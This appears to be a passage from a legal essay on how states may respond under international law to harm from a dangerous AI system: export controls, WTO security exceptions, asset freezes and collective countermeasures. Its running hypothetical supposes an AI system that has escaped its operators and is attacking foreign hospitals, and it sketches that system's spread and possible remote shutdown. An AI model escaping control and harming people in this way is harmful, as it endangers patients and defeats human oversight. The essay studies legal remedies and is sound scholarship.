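Customary international law does not require a state to sell chips to anyone, so a refusal is retorsion if no treaty applies. But most states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers exports as well as imports. Article I requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives any country, including in its export formalities. Article XI broadly prohibits export restrictions, including those imposed through licences, but allows duties and taxes.

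China relied on both articles when it complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022. The US trade representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending, and no panel has heard it. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls it a "surprisingly close call" whether the controls breach the two articles and whether the agreement's security exception would cover them.

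China's argument under Article I looks simple, since exporters face stricter requirements for Chinese customers than for many others. But Jaffe finds no ruling on the merits of such a claim. The United States, the European Union and Japan did not invoke Article I when they challenged China's own limits on rare earth exports, and he infers that governments think it is of little use against export controls. That inference is rather weak, because the article expressly covers exports. Still, Article XI is probably China's better claim, as a licence that officials normally refuse is hard to distinguish from a ban.

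### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations. Two of those situations could matter for chips. One is trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and the other is a "war or other emergency in international relations".

Czechoslovakia tested the GATT's security exception in 1949, when it complained about American licensing of exports to Eastern Europe. It warned that practically anything could count as part of a country's war potential. The GATT's members voted 17 to 1 for the United States. Jaffe's account of the records shows that the members relied on the exception and never decided whether the licences would otherwise have breached Article I.

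Since 2019, WTO panels have rejected the view, which the United States still maintains, that each member judges its own security needs and the WTO cannot review the result. The 2019 panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. It let Russia define its security interests in good faith, but decided for itself whether there was an emergency and found that there was one.

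In 2020 another panel rejected part of Saudi Arabia's defence. It accepted that there was an emergency, but saw no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating Qatari television. In 2022 the United States lost several cases over metal tariffs and a labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeals because the United States has blocked new appointments, so the rulings have not become binding.

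If an injured state's hospitals were under attack and it stopped chip exports to the host, it would have a reasonable argument under these rulings. The attack and the host's refusal to act could amount to an emergency, and denying more chips to the country where the system runs is a plausible protective measure. The argument would be weaker if no harm had happened yet, or if the injured state restricted trade unrelated to the threat, such as imports of the host's wine.

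If Article XXI applies, the refusal does not breach the GATT, and the injured state does not need to show that the host broke the law first. If Article XXI does not apply and the refusal breaches Article I or XI, the injured state would have to justify the refusal as a countermeasure. That defence might fail even if the refusal met every condition, because lawyers dispute whether the WTO's dispute procedure rules out countermeasures.

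### The American chip rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened US controls from 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that it provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Most exports of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also need a licence, because the Bureau considers diversion from those countries more likely than usual.

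The threshold for data centres equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the 20,000 chips in the invented data centre were H100s, renting 4% of them to a Chinese company would exceed the threshold. The rule concerns who uses the chips, so it would not apply merely because an AI system running on them was attacking hospitals.

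National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can need a new American authorisation if their use changes. Refusing to sell a chip is easier to defend under international law than regulating what a foreign company does with one it already owns. In 1982 Washington used similar controls to try to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, and the United States withdrew the controls that November.

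The Bureau's authority under American law is also in some doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

The Bureau also warns "countries that tolerate evasion" that they may face import restrictions, further licensing requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. An injured state might put similar pressure on a host state. But a country does not breach international law merely by tolerating evasion of an American rule, so the United States could not defend an import ban imposed for that reason as a countermeasure. It would have to show that the ban broke no trade obligation or that the security exception covered it.

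Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule removes the licensing control on model weights, which came from a January 2025 regulation that the government never enforced.

### Freezing assets, grounding aircraft and withholding payments

When a state does owe the host what it wants to withhold, it must justify withholding it as a countermeasure. The countermeasure need not be the same kind of act as the breach. To match the host's failure most closely, the injured state would have to let harmful systems on its own territory attack the host's hospitals, which would endanger more patients. The Commission adds that matching may be impossible, because the injured state may have already performed its own obligation or the obligation may have bound only the other state.

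Freezing the host government's bank deposits may violate the immunity that protects foreign state property, as well as breaching agreements with the host. Lawyers disagree about whether this immunity applies when a government orders the freeze without going through a court. Grounding the host's airline would normally breach an air services agreement. Many such agreements let either government lawfully withdraw on a year's notice, but that is too slow for an emergency.

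It is not obvious how to measure the harm a freeze does. Suppose the injured state freezes $500 million of the host's deposits, which could otherwise earn 5% a year. The freeze costs the host:

$500 million × 0.05 ÷ 365 = about $68,000 a day

Compared with $40 million of damage to hospitals, freezing $500 million of the host's deposits looks excessive, but the lost interest of $68,000 a day looks trivial. The lost interest is closer to the real loss if the host will get its money back and does not need it soon. If the host needs the deposits to pay for food imports, the freeze does far more harm than the lost interest suggests, and a tribunal should take that into account.

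### Suspending a treaty for material breach

A state can also suspend a treaty because the other side has broken it. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a "material breach", which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the other party may suspend or terminate it. If there are more, a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach.

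Suspending a treaty under Article 60 releases both states from performing it, whereas a countermeasure leaves the obligation in force and excuses one state for not performing it. Unlike a countermeasure, suspension under Article 60 can apply only to the treaty that the other state has broken.

On 19 May 1992 Hungary tried to end its Danube treaty with Czechoslovakia in this way, giving six days' notice, partly because Czechoslovakia planned to divert the river. The ICJ held that the notice was premature because the diversion had not yet happened. A state therefore cannot use Article 60 against a neighbour merely because it fears what the neighbour's AI project will do.

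In the invented example, the host has breached a customary duty of due diligence, so the injured state has no broken treaty to suspend. If the two states had a treaty to help each other against cyberattacks, the host's refusal to help might be a material breach. But suspending that treaty would release the host from its duty to provide the help the injured state wants.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

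Governments seldom say whether they are relying on retorsion, a treaty exception or a countermeasure. Dias calls the EU's 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument a rare example of explicit reliance on countermeasures. The regulation lets the EU respond to economic coercion by another country, including by suspending obligations it owes that country, where the coercion violates the customary ban on intervention.

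The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Member states must first decide whether coercion has taken place and then how to respond, according to Denar's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина* (2026), a Macedonian article based on reporting by Politico. At least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population must support activating it. In January 2026 the European Parliament called for its use after President Donald Trump threatened to annex Greenland, but the EU chose to negotiate, and Trump later softened his threats.

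Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* proposes letting the European Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control of the response. In October, France and Germany asked for a faster instrument. Denar reports that it would require a qualified majority to block the Commission's measures, rather than to approve them. The Commission planned to present a proposal on 9 December. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and that the constraint is political. It is probably right about the constraint, but a different voting rule could still help by making it harder for a few hesitant governments to stop a response.

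In the invented example, the regulation would not help an EU member whose hospitals were under attack, because the host is not using trade or investment to force a policy on anyone. It might apply if a host threatened to cut off European companies' access to its AI services unless the EU dropped a safety law.

### Is economic pressure itself unlawful?

China's foreign ministry called the American chip rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. Russia, Iran, Cuba and many developing countries also regard sanctions without Security Council approval as unlawful. They can cite the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, in which states agreed that none may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. The Assembly has since passed many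 resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", usually over Western opposition.

Governments that impose sanctions can answer that these resolutions do not bind them and that in 1986 the ICJ did not regard even a total trade ban as intervention. Several of the objectors also use economic pressure. Russia, for example, banned most Western food imports in 2014.

The objection that pressure on the host is unlawful intervention is weaker when the host has broken the law, because the ban on intervention protects choices that a state is free to make. A host that knows a system on its territory is attacking foreign hospitals, and could stop the attack, is not free to let it continue. The European Commission made the same distinction in its 2021 proposal for the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which described unlawful coercion as pressure to do something that the target has no international duty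 to do. Even if the pressure did amount to intervention, the injured state could defend it as a countermeasure, because Article 50 of the ILC Articles does not list the ban on intervention among the obligations that countermeasures must respect.

This reply doesn't work against a host that has done nothing wrong. A powerful state that cuts off a poor country's medicines until that country stops training AI models is interfering with a choice the country is legally free to make. The 1986 judgment still favours the powerful state, but the objection is much stronger here.

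China's commerce ministry also threatened "countermeasures" against the chip rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Governments often use the word for any kind of retaliation. The ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from a consensus between the two presidents, but did not name a legal obligation that Washington had breached. If China responded by withholding goods it had no duty to supply, that would be retorsion, even if the ministry called it a countermeasure.

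### Pressure compared with a remote shutdown

| Measure | Speed | How to undo it | Risk of being force | If the host refuses to act | If the host cannot act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chips | Months or years | Grant licences | None | Slows its AI industry | Does not stop the harm |
| Freezing state assets | Quick to impose, slower to persuade | Release the money | None | Strong if it needs the money | Does not stop the harm |
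| Suspending flights | Quick to impose, slower to persuade | Let flights resume | None | Moderate pressure | Does not stop the harm |
| Remote shutdown | Minutes or hours | Reconnect the machines | Depends on the damage | Stops the system if no other copy is running | Same effect, but probably no breach to justify it |

Refusing to sell chips is especially slow to take effect because the 20,000 chips already in the data centre keep running. If a second shipment of the same size were blocked, the operator would lose $960,000 a day in rent at $2 per chip per hour, but only from the day it would have installed those chips. Few states make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so most injured states could not use this measure.

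Economic measures comply with the ban on force only if the state taking them enforces them through its own banks, ports and customs offices. If it sends warships to stop other countries' cargoes from reaching the host state, it is imposing a blockade, which is a use of force.

Pressure is of little use against a host that is trying and failing to stop the system. The injured state could lawfully end its voluntary aid, but this might leave the host with fewer engineers working to stop the system.

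### Day 5 in the invented example

By day 5 the host has ignored the demand for three days and is in breach. The injured state should first block the data centre's traffic on its own networks, which could protect some hospitals without the host's help. The system may find a route through another country, so the block may not last.

The injured state could then freeze the host's state assets. It made its demand on day 2, and because the host might move the money, it has good reason to treat the freeze as urgent and send the notice and the offer to negotiate afterwards. Suspending flights would add pressure but also strand travellers, and the combined effect of the measures must stay proportionate. Expelling the host's ambassador would be lawful but unwise, because the injured state needs someone to negotiate with.

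None of this is likely to work quickly enough. If the number of infected computers is doubling every 12 hours, it will quadruple even if the host gives in to the freeze after only a day. The injured state may therefore still want the third state's help with a remote shutdown. If the third state makes chips, it can also stop selling them to the host, unless a treaty requires the sales, because any state may use retorsion, whether or not it has been injured.

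If the host does not know about the attack, a clear warning is likely to achieve more than any sanction. If the host is struggling to contain the system, the injured state would do better to offer engineers than to withdraw aid. When the system has escaped but not yet done any harm, retorsion is the main form of pressure the law allows. The injured state could, for example, make next year's voluntary aid conditional on the host isolating the system.

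## May states that were not harmed act when an obligation is owed to all?

The ILC Articles expressly allow only an injured state to take countermeasures. Some governments and scholars think customary law also allows other states to take them when a state breaches an obligation owed to all, such as the ban on genocide. If they are right, and if the duty to control dangerous AI is one of those obligations, dozens of states could take countermeasures against a host that breached it, even if only one of them was harmed.

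### Duties that protect everyone

The ICJ introduced the idea of duties owed to all in its 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment. Barcelona Traction supplied electricity in Spain but was incorporated in Canada. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders. The Court rejected the claim because a wrong done to a Canadian company was for Canada to pursue.

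The Court separated the duties a state owes to another state, for example over the treatment of foreign investors, from those it owes to the international community as a whole. It called the second group of duties "the concern of all states" and said every state has a legal interest in them. Its examples included the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. Lawyers call these obligations erga omnes, Latin for "towards all". The passage made no difference to Belgium's claim, and the Court did not say what a state could do to enforce its legal interest.

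States can also create such duties by treaty. Each party owes an obligation erga omnes partes to all the others because the treaty protects an interest they share. Dias gives regional human rights treaties and treaties on nuclear materials as examples, and notes that the number of parties does not determine whether a treaty creates these obligations. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has more than 190 parties but mostly creates duties between pairs of states. If Chile mistreats Norway's ambassador, normally only Norway has a claim.

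The ILC Articles distinguish injured states from other states to which a duty is owed. Under Article 42, a state is normally injured if the duty was owed to it individually, or if the breach of a wider duty affects it differently from other states. Under Article 48, the other states to which the duty is owed may also demand that the breach stop, and may claim reparation for the victims but not for themselves. If one country invades another, a distant government may call on the invader to withdraw and to compensate the country it attacked.

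### The draft of 2000

Article 48 does not settle whether these other states may use countermeasures to back up their demands. In 2000, James Crawford's proposals led to a draft Article 54 that would have allowed them to. Other states to which the duty was owed could have acted on an injured state's behalf if it asked them to. If a state seriously breached a duty owed to the whole international community, any state could have acted for the victims, even if no other state was injured, as when a government persecutes its own people. States acting together would have had to cooperate to keep their combined response within the rules.

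The draft got a poor reception. *The Countermeasures of Others* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2024) counts 97 states that commented on countermeasures in the General Assembly's legal committee in 2000 and 2001. At least 35 addressed countermeasures by states that were not harmed. Of these, six supported the idea (the five Nordic countries and Mongolia), 13 opposed it (including Brazil, China, Iran, Israel, Japan and Russia) and ten were cautious.

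Several governments thought the draft would undermine the Security Council, which can already organise a collective response. Israel feared it would create a "parallel mechanism" without the Council's coordination and balance. The United Kingdom called countermeasures by states that were not harmed "potentially highly destabilizing of treaty relations". Others doubted that measures by many states would stay proportionate, or thought the list of duties owed to all was so vague that powerful states would abuse it.

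Mongolia made the opposite argument about power. As a small state, it wanted the option of collective action, presumably because it could achieve little against a large country alone. Both arguments are sound, because a right to act for others would help weak victims, but strong states would decide which ones to help. The argument about the Security Council is less convincing when the responsible state is one of the five permanent members, because it can veto any measure against itself.

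The International Law Commission dropped the proposal. In its July 2001 draft, it acknowledged that uninjured states had taken countermeasures, but called the practice "embryonic". In the final commentary, it found "no clearly recognized entitlement" to take them. The final Article 54 preserves the right of the states covered by Article 48 to take "lawful measures" to secure cessation and reparation. The Commission chose this phrase over "countermeasures" to avoid favouring either side. Opponents of countermeasures by uninjured states can read it as covering only retorsion, while supporters can read it as including countermeasures if custom allows them.

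### Sanctions since the 1980s

The case for a customary right rests mainly on sanctions that governments have imposed over wrongs done to others. These are some of the examples that the Commission and later writers cite:

| Target | Measures | Obligation apparently breached | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1982 | European Community members, Australia, Canada and New Zealand banned imports after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands | GATT and agreements on textiles and meat | GATT security exception, for part of the ban |
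| South Africa, 1986 | The United States suspended South African Airways' landing rights over apartheid | A 1947 air services agreement | None obvious |
| Yugoslavia, 1998 | European Community members froze funds and banned flights over the crisis in Kosovo | Air services agreements with Britain, France and Germany | None obvious for the immediate flight ban |
| Syria, from 2011 | The EU, the United States, Turkey and others froze assets and restricted trade over the repression of protesters | Depends on each state's treaties with Syria | Retorsion, for much of the trade |
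| Russia, from 2022 | The EU, the other G7 members and others froze assets and restricted trade, investment and flights over the invasion of Ukraine | WTO rules and bilateral agreements, among others | Security exception or retorsion, for some measures |

The case of Argentina is stronger than it first appears because the European countries, besides banning imports, suspended Argentina's rights under separate agreements on textiles and on mutton and lamb. The import ban probably breached the GATT, but the states behind it relied on the GATT's security exception, which Spain and Brazil disputed. That exception did not apply to the separate agreements. Britain was clearly injured, and the other states acted at its request.

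In 1998, Britain's air agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice to end it. The British government at first planned to give that notice, then banned flights immediately. It said President Slobodan Milosevic had forfeited the right to insist on notice "on moral and political grounds" because of his human rights record. The ban looks like a countermeasure, since Britain plainly breached the agreement and gave a breach by Yugoslavia as its reason. But Britain would probably have mentioned the law if it had believed it had a legal right to act.

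Much of the pressure on Syria is weaker evidence. Syria does not belong to the WTO, so a state with no trade agreement with it could stop trading without breaking any rule. The EU, however, had a 1977 cooperation agreement with Syria and suspended part of it in September 2011. Whether a sanction was retorsion or a breach could thus depend on which government imposed it.

States have also given other legal reasons for suspending treaties. When the Netherlands suspended its aid treaty with Suriname in 1982 after a violent crackdown there, it pleaded a fundamental change of circumstances, a separate ground in treaty law. The United States also pleaded a change of circumstances when it suspended the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2023. It said that earlier "lawful countermeasures" had failed to bring Russia back into compliance.

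In the clearest example of states calling their own measures countermeasures, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used the term before the ICJ to describe their 2017 restrictions on flights from Qatar. They accused Qatar of supporting terrorism in breach of the Riyadh Agreements. As parties to those agreements, they could present themselves as injured and did not need a right to act for others, so the example does little to show whether states that were not harmed may act.

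### Russia's frozen reserves

In late February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and others began blocking the Russian central bank's reserves. About $300 billion is blocked in total, of which about €210 billion is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

The EU first blocked the money under sanctions that its members had to renew unanimously every six months. In December 2025 it also banned the money's return to Russia under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency economic power that requires only a qualified majority, so the ban does not depend on those renewals. But Article 122 is EU law, so it is not a defence under international law.

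Governments have three main ways to defend the freeze under international law. One is to argue that it breaches no obligation because immunity protects a foreign state's property from courts but not from government orders. Dias links this view to the laws of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. A state that takes this view regards the freeze as retorsion, so its action is not evidence that it claims a right to take countermeasures for others, even if its view of immunity is wrong.

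States that were not directly harmed can also claim to be injured themselves. Jackson and Paddeu cite a 2023 *Financial Times* report that the United States wanted to treat allies that had financed Ukraine's economy and army as "specially affected" by Russia's aggression. This would avoid the question of whether uninjured states may act, because injured states may take countermeasures under the ordinary rules. The argument is weak, however, because these states chose to give the aid. If voluntary aid were enough, any rich government could acquire a right to take countermeasures by giving it.

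The third defence is a general-interest countermeasure, taken because Russia owed every state a duty not to commit aggression. The EU has come closest to adopting it. In 2022 its diplomatic service concluded in a research paper that such measures are lawful and that the EU's sanctions on Russia are an example. In January 2023 the EU added a recital to its sanctions, stating that they should stay in place while Russia violates the ban on the use of force. An Italian court described the sanctions as "real countermeasures". The G7 governments have also said they will keep the reserves blocked until Russia pays for the damage to Ukraine, which fits the purpose of obtaining reparation.

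But the recital does not use the word "countermeasures", and France, which voted for the sanctions, rejects the label. The freeze is probably the best example in favour of a right of unharmed states to act, but the governments that imposed it have not agreed that they were exercising such a right.

### Has a customary right emerged?

A customary right requires both state practice and opinio juris, the acceptance of that practice as law. Christian Tams in 2005, Elena Katselli Proukaki in 2010 and Martin Dawidowicz in 2017 all concluded that states have a customary right to take general-interest countermeasures. They re-examined the practice the Commission had called embryonic, found more examples, and judged the practice widespread and consistent. They also thought that governments had received the 2000 draft more favourably than Crawford reported.

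The second element, belief that the conduct is lawful, is the weak point. States rarely name a legal basis, so these studies tend to infer belief from conduct. Dawidowicz argues that the measures could be lawful only as countermeasures. Jackson and Paddeu reply that a government may have thought its conduct lawful for another reason, or knowingly risked breaking the law. They also point out that most of the practice is Western and that Latin American countries have a long tradition of opposing such intervention.

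Governments that have stated a view disagree. Ireland and Poland accept general-interest countermeasures, particularly against breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that states cannot set aside even by agreement. Jackson and Paddeu count Poland among the states that opposed the draft in 2000. Costa Rica also accepts such countermeasures, and Italy has moved from caution to support. Canada sees too little evidence for collective countermeasures in cyberspace, and China, Russia, Iran and Brazil have continued to object to the general idea.

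Dias finds the evidence insufficient but thinks support is growing, led by some EU members and prompted largely by the invasion of Ukraine. Jackson and Paddeu say that, even on a flexible approach to custom, "the law remains uncertain". That seems a fair reading of the record, because a state that claims a new excuse for breaching other states' rights should have to show more than a long list of sanctions, many of which have another explanation. If the right exists, it is most secure for aggression and atrocities, because most of the practice concerns them.

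Dias adds that general-interest countermeasures, if lawful, would have to meet the same conditions as any other countermeasure. A state acting for others still could not use force or skip the prior demand.

### Suing and enforcing

In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the ICJ under the 1948 Genocide Convention over the treatment of Myanmar's Rohingya minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no harm, unlike Bangladesh, which had taken in most of the refugees. The Court rejected the objection in 2022 because all parties to the Convention share an interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may hold another responsible for a breach, even if the breach did not specially affect it. The Court had taken the same approach in its 2012 judgment in Belgium's case against Senegal under the Convention against Torture.

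Supporters of general-interest countermeasures can argue that a right is of little use if its holder cannot enforce it. This argument has some force because most states have not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over all their disputes, and many breaches never reach a court. But the judgment confirms only that a state may make a claim, which Article 48 already allows. Dias points out that a legal interest does not by itself entitle a state to take countermeasures.

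There is also a good reason to treat lawsuits and countermeasures differently. When The Gambia sues, Myanmar can answer the allegations, and judges decide whether it broke the law. A state that takes countermeasures makes that decision itself and imposes the consequences before anyone else has reviewed it. If 50 states did this, Myanmar would face 50 separate decisions about whether it broke the law and how much pressure was proportionate, rather than the single judgment it would face if they all joined a lawsuit.

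Opponents of general-interest countermeasures also cite the ICJ's 1986 judgment about the contras. The Court said that only the victims of Nicaragua's alleged support for rebels could take countermeasures, and that the United States could not. Dias thinks the Court may have meant only that the United States had not met the conditions in that case.

### Which duties about AI could be owed to all?

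The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025 is the strongest recent support for expanding the list of duties owed to all. The Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions is owed erga omnes, because all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. It also held that the duties in the main climate treaties are erga omnes partes. It held that uninjured states may demand that a breach stop, but did not say whether they may take countermeasures.

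This reasoning could cover a dangerous AI system that damaged a shared environment, for example by causing a large chemical release into the ocean, but it would not cover the system's attacks on hospitals. The opinion is more relevant to emissions from the data centre's power supply than to anything the system does to foreign computers. The internet runs on cables and machines that have owners and are mostly on some state's territory. A lawyer might still call it a global commons, but it is hard to treat it like the atmosphere based on this opinion alone.

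The duty to protect life is a better candidate. In 1970 the Court included duties to respect basic human rights among those owed to all, and the UN Human Rights Committee considers that every party to the main treaty on civil and political rights has a legal interest in the others' compliance. If a government let an AI system endanger patients in its own hospitals, there might be no injured state, in which case only states covered by Article 48 could complain. For patients abroad, the claim would depend on how far the host's human rights duties extend beyond its borders, which is disputed.

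Arms treaties may matter more for the worst cases. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each party to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons. A host state that knew an AI company's system was helping someone develop one, and did nothing, would probably breach a duty owed to all the other parties. But the treaty would not cover dangerous uses of AI that don't involve biological weapons.

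The duty of due diligence, which the injured state relies on in the invented example, seems to be owed to the particular states whose rights the host allows others to violate, rather than to all states. No court has held that every failure to stop a harmful computer operation is a wrong against all states. If it were, any state could claim a legal interest in almost any serious ransomware attack launched from another country.

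A future AI treaty could settle the matter for its parties by stating that each owes its duties to all the others. It could also go further than Article 48 by creating obligations that fall under Article 42, where a breach injures every other party if it radically changes their position with respect to performing the obligation. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, under which each state disarms because the others do. A ban on training certain AI models might work the same way. If one party secretly trained a banned model, the others' reason for holding back could disappear. Each would then be injured in its own right and could take countermeasures without relying on a general-interest exception. A minor breach, such as submitting an inspection report late, would be unlikely to have that effect.

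### If the system threatens 30 more countries

Suppose hospitals in 30 other countries use the same software as those in the injured state, and the escaped system could reach them at any time. Those countries have an obvious interest in stopping it, but they have not been harmed, so the host has not yet breached a duty to prevent harm to them.

States that the system has not reached might argue that they are already paying for protection. If each has spent $5 million disconnecting and repairing hospital computers, that is a real cost and, unlike aid to Ukraine, not entirely voluntary. But a state must show that a breach occurred before it can claim to be specially affected by it, and it is doubtful that ordinary precautions against a danger can substitute for the harm itself. If the system reaches one of these countries and the host knows this but still does nothing, that country is injured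 and may take countermeasures in proportion to its own loss. As the attack spreads, more states acquire this right without needing an exception for duties owed to all.

If the host does owe its duty to all 30, because of a treaty or because the system is poisoning a shared sea, they may demand that it act and support the demand with retorsion. Countermeasures would be a legal gamble. They would also be hard to keep within bounds. If the injured state and the 30 others each imposed losses of $10 million on the host, the total would be:

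31 × $10 million = $310 million

Each measure would seem modest compared with the $40 million of damage to the hospitals, but together they would cost the host nearly eight times that amount. For this reason, the 2000 draft would have required the states to coordinate. Without that rule, each state could insist that it had complied with the law and blame the others for the excess.

In the early alarm case, if a treaty required the host state to report the escape and it failed to do so, every other party could demand a report. Few would need countermeasures to press that demand, since they could withhold voluntary cooperation instead.

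This does little to help the third state that has the cyber force the injured state lacks, because the host has neglected a duty that it probably owes only to the country with the damaged hospitals. To disable the data centre itself, the third state would need to show that it may act for an injured ally regardless of the kind of obligation the host has broken.

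## Why do Estonia and France disagree about countermeasures by allies?

In 2019 Estonia said that states may take countermeasures in support of an injured ally, and France said they may not. The third state in the invented example may itself disable the data centre only if Estonia is right.

Governments use the phrase "collective countermeasures" both for help to an ally and for measures that enforce an obligation owed to all. Delerue, in *States’ Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, distinguishes them by their grounds. A state that helps an ally relies on the ally's request, while a state that enforces an obligation owed to all relies on the importance of the rule, whether or not anyone has asked it to act. Other states have both grounds when an invaded country asks for help, but probably have only the request when a country asks for help because its hospitals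 are suffering from a host state's neglect of its duty of due diligence.

### What the two governments said

On 29 May 2019, Kersti Kaljulaid, then Estonia's president, told a conference on cyber conflict that Estonia was "furthering the position" that states not directly injured "may apply countermeasures to support the state directly affected" (Just Security, *Estonia Speaks Out on Key Rules for Cyberspace*, 2019). She said these countermeasures would have to respect proportionality and the other customary rules. She wanted states to be able to respond together when diplomacy is not enough and the law does not allow force.

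France's Ministry of the Armies took the opposite view that September, in a paper on how international law applies to cyber operations. The ministry wrote that "collective countermeasures are not authorised", so France could not take them in response to an infringement of another state's rights. France repeated this position at the UN in 2021.

Schmitt and Watts (2021) point out in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* that neither government gave legal reasons. It is also unclear how far apart the two were in 2019, because to "further" a position can mean to campaign for a rule that does not exist yet. Delerue reads the speech this way, which would mean that Estonia and France agreed about the existing law and differed only over whether it should change. An article in Just Security instead describes the speech as an unequivocal claim that states already have the right.

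Estonia's second statement, which the UN published in 2021, removed most of this doubt. It listed retorsion, countermeasures and self-defence, and said these measures "can be either individual or collective". States can plainly carry out retorsion and self-defence together, so Estonia seems to think existing law treats countermeasures the same way.

### Help for small states or limits on strong ones

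For three weeks in April and May 2007, floods of traffic overwhelmed the websites of Estonia's government, banks and news media. Estonia accused Russia. Lawyers have since asked whether Estonia could have invoked NATO's collective defence clause. The clause requires an armed attack, and Delerue doubts that the floods of traffic were one. If they were not, Estonia's allies could protest and use retorsion, but had no clear right to disable the machines behind the traffic.

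A small state can take countermeasures without a cyber force. For example, it could close its territorial sea to the responsible state's ships, or deny that state's aircraft overflight rights that a treaty guarantees. Just Security objects that such measures work slowly and cannot stop the attack. They may also hurt a small country more than its large neighbour. Estonia's rule would let the small country turn to an ally that can reach the attacking machines.

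France has not explained why it rejects countermeasures by allies, but lawyers usually defend this position as a way to limit escalation. If five allies act on the same bad evidence, the host suffers five wrongful operations instead of one and may take countermeasures against each ally. A powerful state could also press a dependent ally to request an operation that the powerful state already wanted.

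Just Security replies that collective countermeasures would have to be proportionate and could only aim to end a breach or obtain reparation, so they would be stabilising if states followed the law. That is probably true, but it does not answer the objection, which is about states that misread the facts or ignore the limits.

Schmitt and Watts find both positions predictable. France has a substantial cyber force and can respond for itself, while Estonia borders Russia and relies on allies for its security. This may explain the two positions, but France's position also limits what France can do for its allies. Because France also thinks that any unauthorised access to foreign systems breaches sovereignty, it could not even search a foreign data centre on Estonia's behalf without some other legal ground.

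### Where other governments stand

By June 2025, 33 states had published their views on international law in cyberspace, and Delerue found that 11 of them had commented on countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured. He counts six that clearly support some form of such countermeasures: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Three of the six mention only obligations owed to all, so their support would not help the third state in the invented example.

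| State | Date | To enforce an obligation owed to all | To help a victim that asks, whatever the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | May 2019, July 2021 | Not addressed separately | Argued for it in 2019, apparently treated it as lawful in 2021 |
| France | September 2019 | Not addressed separately | No |
| New Zealand | December 2020 | Not addressed separately | Open to it in limited circumstances |
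| Canada | April 2022 | Not addressed separately | No, for lack of evidence |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Poland | December 2022 | Yes | Not addressed |
| Denmark | July 2023 | Leans towards it | Unclear |
| Ireland | July 2023 | Yes, in limited circumstances | Probably |
| Costa Rica | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Austria | April 2024 | Yes | Not addressed |
| Colombia | February 2025 | Yes | Not addressed |

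Costa Rica is the clearest supporter of Estonia's idea. It accepts countermeasures by third states in response to breaches of obligations owed to all "or upon request by the injured State". It has the same practical reasons as Estonia for this position, since it has no army and ransomware had paralysed its tax and customs systems the year before it stated its view.

Ireland's position is harder to classify because it resembles both Poland's and Estonia's. Ireland says that "third party or collective countermeasures" are permissible in limited circumstances, particularly against breaches of peremptory norms, which is close to Poland's view. Its closeness to Estonia comes from adding that they matter especially to states without the technology to mount their own operation. Delerue records Ireland as accepting both kinds but suspects that it may have conflated them.

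Denmark's position depends on one ambiguous sentence, which mentions both a breach of an obligation owed to the international community and a request by the victim for other states' help. If Denmark requires both, its view resembles part of the draft article that the International Law Commission dropped after 2000. Even that draft was narrower than Estonia's position, because it let a state act for a victim only if the breached obligation was also owed to the state acting.

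The United Kingdom has avoided taking a side. Suella Braverman, then attorney general, said in 2022 that some countries cannot respond to hostile cyber operations alone, and that states could consider how the law "accommodates, or could accommodate" their calls for help. That wording leaves open whether allies already have a right to take countermeasures.

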